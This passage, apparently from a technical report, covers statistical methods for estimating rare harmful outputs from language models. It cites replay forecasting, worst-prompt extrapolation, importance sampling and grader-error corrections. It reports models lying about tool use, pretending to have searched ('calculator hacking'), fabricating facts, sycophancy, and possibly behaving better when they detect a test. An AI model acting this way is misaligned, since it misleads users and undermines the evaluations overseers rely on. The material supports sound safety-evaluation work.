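Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic had trouble telling users' complaints from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A daily average over all sessions would have diluted its effect, and a developer would have had to divide the data by both date and idle time to isolate it. Anthropic had a similar problem the year before, when three overlapping infrastructure bugs in Claude first looked like normal variation,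 as InfoQ (2025) reported.

### Forecasting harm rates from old conversations

The choice of window also affects comparisons between an old model and a new one. OpenAI researchers have tried to forecast a new model's rates before release by replaying past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

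1. Draw a random sample of recent user messages to the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use another model to label each response for known kinds of misbehaviour, and take the share it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, measure the real rate with the same labelling method.

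The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 categories of behaviour, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tool use. They froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

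Replayed conversations have the advantage of looking real. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with users.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replay method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test built from real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Nine categories had such a test, and over three releases their real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and challenging prompts in seven (54%).

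Three of the six misses for challenging prompts concerned extremism, where the test had recorded no failures for any of the models and so could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, replay would score nine out of ten and challenging prompts seven out of ten. The extremism rates were also very low. The apparent rise with GPT-5.4 started from GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 responses, or about two cases in a sample of 200,000.

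Replay had more difficulty beating a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Its success in the categories that changed most is limited evidence for replay, because the old rate is bound to be a bad forecast there, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

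The results varied widely by category, as these rates per 100,000 responses show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay caught the threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast based on the old rate would have missed. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor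 of about 2.5.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but an individual forecast can still be badly wrong.

#### Variation while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues also measured how much the rates varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the change between models was larger, so the biggest changes tended to come with new models.

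They acknowledge a confounder in the comparison. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings while each model was in use, so some of the weekly movement may come from those changes and some from changes in what people asked.

Chance probably contributes too. The sample for the original GPT-5 had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week. Its weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero with no change in the model or its users.

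Someone who compares the last week of an old model with the first week of a new one can easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. Using several weeks on each side would help, as would windows of equal length. In this study, the windows ranged from two weeks for GPT-5.4 to 14 for GPT-5, so a one-day fault would have moved the GPT-5.4 average about seven times as much as the GPT-5 average.

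The starting date matters as well. The researchers measured GPT-5.4 from the 7th to the 21st day after its release. That window would miss an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within five days. Replay before release could have caught that update if OpenAI had been tracking sycophancy, but it can't predict a fault introduced later, as happened with Grok.

The researchers also had to choose what period the old conversations would come from. A long period covers more subjects and seasons, while a recent one is closer to the conversations the new model will have. They chose long periods but later concluded that recent data might have worked better. In a separate test, they replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The age of the chats may explain part of the gap,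 but WildChat also had different users.

#### What the 0.91 correlation measures

Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most of that correlation comes from the large differences between categories, so it is weaker evidence that replay can predict failures than it seems. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses and produced extremist content in fewer than five. Any forecast that gets the order of the categories roughly right will have a high correlation.

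Across the 20 categories, the correlation between the replay forecasts and the published GPT-5.4 rates is about 0.88. Using the GPT-5.2 rates as the forecast, without any replay, gives a correlation of about 0.87.

The correlation is even weaker evidence about individual prompts. Each of the 60 points is an average over very many conversations, and the replayed prompts are different from those users sent after release. A forecast of 25 failures per 100,000 could be exactly right whether the failures were spread across all subjects or came from a single kind of question. Inferring from the 0.91 correlation that replay can identify the dangerous prompts would be the ecological fallacy again.

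#### The smallest rate that replay can detect

OpenAI says its replay experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages (0.0005%). At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, and about 37% of samples that size would contain none.

The threshold for discovering an unknown kind of misbehaviour in real traffic was higher, at 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 responses. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic, which is reassuring only about common problems. Finding rarer failures requires other methods, such as oversampling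 risky prompts.

These limits also depend on time. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of responses for 16 hours adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the average over a year.

### Weighing long windows against short ones

A long window contains more cases, so its rate is more stable. A short window gives an earlier warning and dilutes a brief fault less, but its rate is noisier. The best length depends on the size and duration of the change. With a million conversations a month, the expected numbers of failures are:

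| Situation | Worst hour | Worst day | Worst week | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rate of 0.01% | 0.14 | 3.3 | 23 | 303 |
| 5% for 16 hours | 69 | 1,112 | 1,132 | 1,412 |
| 0.1% for 16 hours | 1.4 | 23 | 43 | 323 |
| Permanent rise to 0.012% | 0.17 | 4.0 | 28 | 364 |

(These are averages for a given hour, day or week, affected by the fault if there is one. The highest count in a long series will be larger by chance.)

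The 5% fault stands out within an hour. Suppose the developer checks every conversation as it happens and triggers an alarm when there are four failures in any clock hour. At the normal failure rate, a false alarm would occur about once every eight years, but this fault would typically produce four failures in under five minutes.

The weaker fault, at 0.1%, has only about a 58% chance of setting off that alarm during its 16 hours. The daily count would show it clearly, with about 23 failures instead of three. In the quarterly total, it adds about 20 failures to 303, which is little more than the typical chance variation of about 17.

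The permanent rise, by contrast, is easier to detect in a longer window. Four failures in a day instead of 3.3 is not evidence of a rise, and the weekly difference is about the size of ordinary noise. But 364 failures in a quarter instead of 303 would be hard to explain by chance. A developer who watched only short windows could miss a lasting deterioration that harms more people over a few years than the weaker fault did in 16 hours.

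It therefore makes sense to report both a long average and the rate in the worst short period. The highest of many noisy rates is high by chance, as with small groups, so readers should also see how high the worst period would be if the underlying rate never changed. In a quarter with a constant failure rate of 0.01%, the worst of the 91 days would typically have eight or nine failures, about two and a half times the daily average. The developer should also fix the length of the short period in advance, because the worst hour will almost always have a higher rate than the worst day.

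For the quarter with the 5% fault, the developer could write: "From April to June, 1,412 of about 3.03 million conversations failed (0.047%). In the worst 24 hours, 1,112 of about 33,300 failed (3.3%), because of a faulty update that was live for 16 hours. By chance alone, we would expect eight or nine failures on the worst day." A reader can subtract the worst day to find that the rate for the rest of the quarter was 0.01%.

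## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

A developer can regroup the cases to find failures that an average hides, but not failures that never happened during the test. If a test has no failures, the measured harm rate is zero for every topic, language and week.

Tests often miss rare failures because users send far more prompts than a test contains. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably not include such a prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred. Even a test that includes one can miss the failure if the model happens to give a harmless answer.

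### The rule of three

If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance that $N$ independent cases contain no failures is $(1-p)^N$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is the solution to

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had no deaths or complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and advise using it only for more than 30 cases.

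Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make the same point about AI tests in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, writing that "zero is not a rate". One study they cite found no instances of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 0.11%.

The bound tightens slowly. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.01% takes 30,000 cases without a failure. A million such cases are still compatible with a rate of 0.0003%, or 3,000 failures in a billion responses.

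The bound also applies only to the average over the cases tested. If a million conversations have no failures and the developer divides them into 1,000 equal topics, the upper bound is 0.0003% for the pooled rate but 0.3% for any one topic. To lower every topic's bound to 0.01%, the developer would need 30 million conversations with no failures. If 1,000 different prompts each get one harmless response, the model could still always fail on as many as 0.3% of prompts.

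Repeating the same prompts does not help with this. If a developer takes 100 responses to each of ten prompts, the 1,000 responses bound the average risk on those ten prompts at 0.3%. But because the developer has tried only ten prompts, prompts on which the model always fails could still make up about 26% of the population even if none appeared in the test.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing failed. Researchers mostly at Anthropic tried to get more out of each prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the per-prompt risk of every test prompt, which can be above zero even if the first response was harmless. They then use the riskiest prompts in the test to forecast three quantities for a larger number of prompts, $n$:

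- the worst-prompt risk, which is the highest per-prompt risk among the $n$ prompts
- the share of prompts whose risk is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%
- the chance of any failure if each prompt gets one response, which is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$ when prompt $i$ has risk $p_i$

The method for worst-prompt risk has six steps (all logarithms are natural):

1. Estimate the risk $p$ of each of the $m$ test prompts.
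2. Turn each risk into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Higher risks have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate $S$, the share of all prompts that would score higher. Schwarzer and Niekum infer from a graph that Jones and colleagues used $i/(m+1)$ for the $i$-th highest score.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$, to the ten points. The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer prompts have higher scores.
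5. Find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, by setting $S = 1/n$.
6. Turn that score back into a risk with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

Step 5 gives

$$-\log n = a\psi + b, \qquad \psi = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The paper's last line mistakenly has $\log n - b$ instead of $\log n + b$, which Schwarzer and Niekum give correctly. The error is presumably only in the printed formula, since forecasts made with the wrong sign would be very inaccurate.

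The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest of many values approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which $\log S$ is close to a straight line at high scores. This assumption about the model and the prompts can be wrong.

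#### A worked example

Substituting the formula for $\psi$ into step 6 gives

$$-\log p = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the worst-prompt risk is 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. Then $-\log p$ falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third, and the forecast continues that pattern:

| Prompts | $-\log p$ | Worst-prompt risk |
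|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

Multiplying the risk by ten each time would give 10% for 10,000 prompts and an absurd 100% for 100,000. With the score, the forecast can approach 100% but never exceed it.

In this example, $a$ is about −5.68 and $b$ about −15.58. The printed formula would give a risk of 99% at 10,000 prompts instead of 4.6%.

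The same line gives the share of prompts whose risk is above a threshold. The risk reaches 10% when $n$ is about 51,000, so about one prompt in 51,000 should have a risk above 10%.

The average harm rate would show almost none of this. The worst of 1,000 prompts has a risk of 1%, which adds only 0.001 percentage points to the average.

#### Accuracy

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects, using 100,000 model-written prompts for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its word probabilities without generating responses. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000.

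The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst-prompt risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of over 1,000 on average.

Many of those misses may matter little, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny. The average absolute error was under two percentage points, but small absolute errors can still be large relative to the true risk. An error of 0.1 percentage points is negligible when the true risk is 10% but is roughly a hundredfold overestimate when the true risk is 0.001%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules for probabilities this small.

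In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each prompt at least 100 times and counted the responses that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether the risk for the worst prompt would exceed 50%.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. In the main experiment, the method underestimated the worst-prompt risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

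#### When the prompts change

Jones and colleagues assumed that users' prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. They did not study what happens when users find new uses for a model or attackers adapt to it. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than the billions a popular chatbot receives.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method can fail even when the population stays the same. They applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection of real chats, to forecast the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

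They trace the errors to three causes. Chance variation in the ten or so highest scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the true relation between $\log S$ and the score is curved, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears in real use, the forecast tends to be too low.

Suppose the table above describes most prompts, but one prompt in 50,000 belongs to a hot spot, a kind of prompt on which the model nearly always fails. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the hot spot. If it does, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 13%. But 100,000 prompts would contain two from the hot spot on average, so the actual worst-prompt risk would probably be close to 100%.

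This may explain why Jones and colleagues had fewer underestimates. For each subject, a model wrote all their prompts from the same instructions, so the prompts were presumably more alike than those of real users. A developer forecasting for real users should expect results closer to those from WildChat.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can fix this if common prompts carry little information about the rare ones. They instead trained models so that the riskiest prompts would follow the line more closely. In two artificial tasks, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. This training doesn't help an outside auditor, who has to assess the model as it is.

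### Reaching rare prompts in steps

Instead of extrapolating, a tester can move towards the rare failures in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this for two expensive faults, extremely long responses and endless repetition. Their method splits one rare event into a chain of likelier ones. For long responses, it works as follows:

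1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses, and use the shortest of those lengths as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the response below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again. The rules for accepting changes aim to make the new set representative of all prompts above the threshold.
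4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with rising thresholds until at least a tenth of the set reaches the length that counts as a failure.
5. Multiply the shares together.

If the tester completes $k$ stages, each keeping a tenth of the prompts, and a share $u$ of the final set fails, the estimated probability is

$$\hat p = 0.1^k \times u$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, the length that counted as a failure. The estimated failure rate, from 3,700 prompts, was $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 0.03%. A tester would expect only about one failure in 3,700 random prompts, too few for a useful estimate.

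Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary random sampling in four settings, and the average estimates fell within the margin of error in all of them. They did not check probabilities much lower than the ones in those settings.

The method needs a measure of severity that rises gradually towards failure, such as length. A binary label of "harmful" or "harmless" would not work because it has no intermediate thresholds. A tester could use a grader's harm score instead, but the chain will be inefficient if prompts with middling scores are no closer to failure than those with low scores.

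#### Which prompts the probability refers to

The estimates depend heavily on where the random prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues built each prompt from 40 tokens picked at random using a language model's internal word representations. When they changed which model supplied the representations, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of an extremely long response was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another.

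The researchers warn readers to treat the figures as controlled comparisons and "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The prompts are unlike ordinary messages, since the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method can still show which of two models is more prone to a fault on the same prompts. With a common source, the estimates for long responses from ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

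The same caution applies to every harm rate, because each is an average over some population of prompts. It is easier to overlook when the rate is very small, since a figure such as 0.03% looks like a fixed property of the model.

### Rare responses to a known prompt

Sometimes the developer already has the dangerous prompt, and only the harmful response is rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models that their makers had trained to refuse such requests. They first took the single response that each model produces when it always picks the likeliest next word. Then they sampled 10,000 responses to each request with the usual randomness. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response:

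| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples per request. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B when there were few samples, but to more requests after about 1,000. A developer who compared them on only a few samples could pick the model that gives harmful responses to more requests when users keep retrying.

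The 74.0% is the rate of at least one failure in 10,000 tries, not the risk of a harmful answer in one conversation. It is most relevant to someone who can ask repeatedly, or to a request that thousands of people make.

#### Estimating the risk with fewer responses

Sampling 10,000 responses per request is expensive, and even that many cannot measure a risk much below 0.01%. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a version of the model that fails more often and then correct for the difference. For $k$ responses $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the failure-prone version, the estimated risk is

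$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

$P(x_i)$ is the probability that the real model would give response $x_i$ to the prompt, $Q(x_i)$ is the probability that the failure-prone version would give it, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. Anyone with access to the models' word probabilities can easily calculate $P(x_i)$ and $Q(x_i)$.

Suppose the failure-prone version gives a certain harmful response one time in ten, and the real model gives it one time in 10,000. Each occurrence then counts as a thousandth of a failure. If the failure-prone version gives 1,000 responses, about 100 will be the harmful one. Together they count as a tenth of a failure, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated risk of 0.01%. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of weights for their mathematics problems, but applied them to prompts rather than responses.

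The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that they could estimate a risk of about 0.01% from 500 responses. The same number of responses from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. They also report some risks as low as a few in a trillion, but 10,000 ordinary responses are too few to confirm a risk that small.

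#### Different wordings of the same request

A precise estimate for one prompt may say little about a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about five in a trillion to 0.15% for the worst rewording. (Picking the highest of 25 estimates will exaggerate such differences somewhat.)

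They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst-prompt risk among the rest. If $F(t)$ is the share of prompts with a risk of at most $t$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts has a higher risk is

$$1 - F(t)^n$$

The forecasts were close to the actual results. But the split was random, so nearly every request would have had some rewordings in both parts. The experiment therefore shows that the method can forecast risk for new wordings of familiar requests, but leaves open whether it can do so for new kinds of request.

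#### Failures that the reweighting misses

Reweighting can give a badly wrong estimate if the failure-prone version of the model fails in different ways from the real one. A failure that never appears in the sample adds nothing to the estimate, however likely it is in real use.

Reichherzer and colleagues saw this happen with a model they fine-tuned (trained further) to write more secure code. On one programming task, the failure-prone version's sample included none of the insecure programs that the fine-tuned model wrote, and the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low. On another task with the same problem, the estimate was 11 times too high because one rare failure appeared in the sample and carried almost all the weight. The usual margin of error doesn't account for missing failures because it is calculated only from what is in the sample.

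They instead extrapolate from a version of the model in which failures are common. They measure the failure rate there, estimate how quickly the logarithm of the rate falls on the way back to the real model, and extend that line to the real model. If 10% of responses fail and each step towards the real model divides the rate by ten, the rate four steps away is 0.001%. Dividing by eight at each step would give 0.0024%, so the result is sensitive to the slope.

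They tested this on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, and compared each estimate with a direct count. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled responses, whereas a direct count can take hundreds of thousands. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. For the two tasks on which reweighting failed, the extrapolated estimates were 1.31 and 0.86 times the direct count.

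Reweighting was usually closer than extrapolation to the true rate when the sample contained nearly all the ways in which the real model failed. In one such case, extrapolation gave five times the true rate. An auditor can't tell beforehand which situation applies, so Reichherzer and colleagues calculate both estimates from the same responses and use the reweighted one as a check. All their evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code, so the results could differ for conversational harms.

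In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the failure-prone version. They devote more of their sampling to unfinished responses that seem likely to end in failure.

#### A guaranteed minimum

The methods so far give estimates. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the risk of a single prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so the probabilities of any distinct harmful responses add up to no more than the prompt's total risk. The researchers search for likely harmful responses and add up their probabilities. If the search misses some, the bound is lower and less useful, but it is still correct as long as the grader labels the responses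 correctly.

The lower bounds are often extremely small. For a request for advice on robbing a bank, the best lower bound for Llama 3.2 3B was 0.00013%, or about one in 750,000. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation produced no harmful responses and gave an upper bound of 10%, so the true risk could be anywhere between 0.00013% and 10%. For another prompt and model, the lower bound at one setting was about $10^{-34}$, which is effectively zero.

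A lower bound of this kind can prove that a failure is possible, and it comes with examples that the developer can use for further training. It can't show that a model is safe, because a low bound may only mean that the search missed more likely failures.

### Grader errors at very low rates

Every method that counts harmful responses needs a person or a model to recognise them. As with the rare-disease test described earlier, false alarms can outnumber real detections when failures are rare. If the grader catches a share $c$ of the real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless responses, and the true harm rate is $R$, the measured rate is

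$$M = cR + f(1-R)$$

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula at Pinterest to study how often people see content that breaks its rules. They point out that if 0.1% of views involve such content and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. With a grader that also catches 90% of real failures, the results at different harm rates are:

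| True harm rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 99% |

The measured rate hardly changes between the last two rows, although the true rate falls by a factor of ten, so a developer who made that improvement would see almost no sign of it. The same false alarms would make failures look more evenly spread across topics than they are, because they can occur in every topic while the real failures may occur in only one.

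#### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a standard correction:

$$R = \frac{M - f}{c - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to scores from model graders and adds a confidence interval. Dobi and colleagues suggest using the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that means correcting any measured rate below about 1%.

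But at very low harm rates, the correction requires knowing $f$ more precisely than most developers can measure it. Suppose a developer tests the grader on 10,000 harmless responses and it wrongly flags 10, for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. By chance, the count could easily have been 7 or 13, so the estimate is uncertain by about 0.03 percentage points. If the true harm rate is 0.01%, that uncertainty is three times as large as the harm rate itself, and the corrected rate could be negative.

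It's usually better for people to check the flagged responses. With a true rate of 0.01%, the grader in the table would flag about 1,090 of a million responses, of which about 90 would be real failures. Checking that many by hand is feasible and removes nearly all the false alarms. The developer can then divide the 90 by 0.9 to allow for the failures the grader missed.

#### Effects on the rare-failure methods

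Repeated sampling gives a grader more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a request that never draws a harmful response still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can make mistakes, so some of the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B may be false alarms. But only 17.9% of requests to Olmo 3 7B drew any flag. If the grader raised false alarms equally often for every model, they could explain the flags on only about 18% of requests to Llama, and most of the 74.0% would be real.

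Reweighting is more sensitive to grading errors. The failure-prone version refuses less often than the real model, so an ordinary refusal typically has a weight above 1. If the grader wrongly flags one such refusal in a sample of 1,000, the error adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the estimated risk. A true risk of 0.01% would then appear at least ten times too high. Anyone using this method should check by hand the responses flagged as harmful that have the largest weights.

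Jones and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiment by calculating the probability of one exact sentence, which requires no grader. This method doesn't count any other wording of the same dangerous information.

#### Graders that miss failures

A grader can also miss most failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that graded conversations with AI agents handling customers' transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a grader reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate could be around 50%. According to the paper, a reported rate of zero does not by itself limit how high the true rate could be, because a grader that never flags anything would also report zero.

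The rule of three therefore has to allow for the share of failures that the grader catches. If that share is $c$, no flags in $N$ responses give an upper bound of about

$$\frac{3}{cN}$$

If a grader catches only a fifth of failures, 1,000 responses without a flag put the upper bound on the harm rate at 1.5%, instead of the 0.3% for a grader that catches every failure. The developer needs human reviewers to measure the catch rate $c$ on failures like the ones in question, because a grader that catches 90% of common failures may catch a much smaller share of a kind nobody has seen before.

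## Where the comparison with geography fails

Merging topics changes harm rates just as merging census tracts changes population figures. But AI failures differ from census data in six ways, each of which affects what a developer should measure. Some of these differences are smaller when AI failures are compared with mining or crime maps instead.

### A test set is not a census

A census aims to count everyone, so dividing a large area into smaller ones reveals differences that the average hid. A test set is only a sample of unlimited possible prompts, and dividing it into smaller groups only rearranges the prompts already in it. In the dose example, where the risky conversations make up 0.1% of use, if a developer draws 1,000 test prompts at random from real use, there is a 37% chance that the test set will contain no questions about doses in that language.

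Geographic data have gaps too. Victims don't report every crime, for instance, and many surveys reach only a sample of households. But a statistical office can list a country's addresses and check which ones it missed, whereas nobody can list all possible prompts.

Records of real use are closer to a census, at least of past conversations, and a developer can learn a lot by regrouping them. With a test set, fine grouping is most useful for showing what the test left out. Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 prompts by 50 languages and 100 topics. Even if every combination were equally likely, about 680 of the 5,000 combinations would have no prompts. The developer should write new prompts for those gaps rather than report them as free of failures.

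### Prompts have no fixed distances

Nearby places tend to be alike, a pattern geographers call Tobler's first law, so merging neighbouring areas often loses little information. Distance depends partly on how it is measured. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that houses at the same road distance from a hospital can have very different travel times. But by any sensible measure, a next-door neighbour is closer than someone in another country.

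Different measures of closeness between prompts can disagree completely. Questions about the right dose for a 12 kg child and a 21 kg child look almost identical but need different answers. A Swahili translation of the first question needs the same answer as the original, despite sharing few words with it. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so similar meaning doesn't guarantee similar risk.

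A developer who wants to infer the risk of an untested prompt from similar prompts should therefore check that the chosen measure of similarity predicts risk. Geostatistics, the branch of statistics that grew out of mining, has a tool for this called the semivariogram. Gotway Crawford and Young, in *Change of support*, define it for two points $s$ and $u$ as

$$\gamma(s-u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[Z(s) - Z(u)]$$

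In a mine, $Z$ could be the metal content of the rock at each point. For prompts, it would be each prompt's risk, which the developer would have to estimate from many responses. If the risks of similar prompts differ as much as those of dissimilar ones, the measure does not help locate failures.

Because prompts have no fixed distances between them, developers also have more freedom in how they group them. Mapmakers usually merge only areas that touch, but a developer can group any prompts together. With more possible groupings, it is easier to find one that looks good by chance.

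### Some users look for weak points

The pooled rate is the risk in a conversation picked at random. Most residents don't seek out the most dangerous street in their city, but a malicious user may search for the prompt most likely to produce a harmful answer. Someone who knows of a hot spot with a 10% harm rate faces a 10% risk there, even if the average is 0.01%. The gap remains large when that person tries repeatedly (assuming independent tries):

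| Tries | Chance of a failure in random conversations | Chance of a failure in the hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

People can find many such weak points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That count is not a harm rate, and dividing it by the number of attempts would give a success rate for people trying to break the models, which is weak evidence about the risk to ordinary users.

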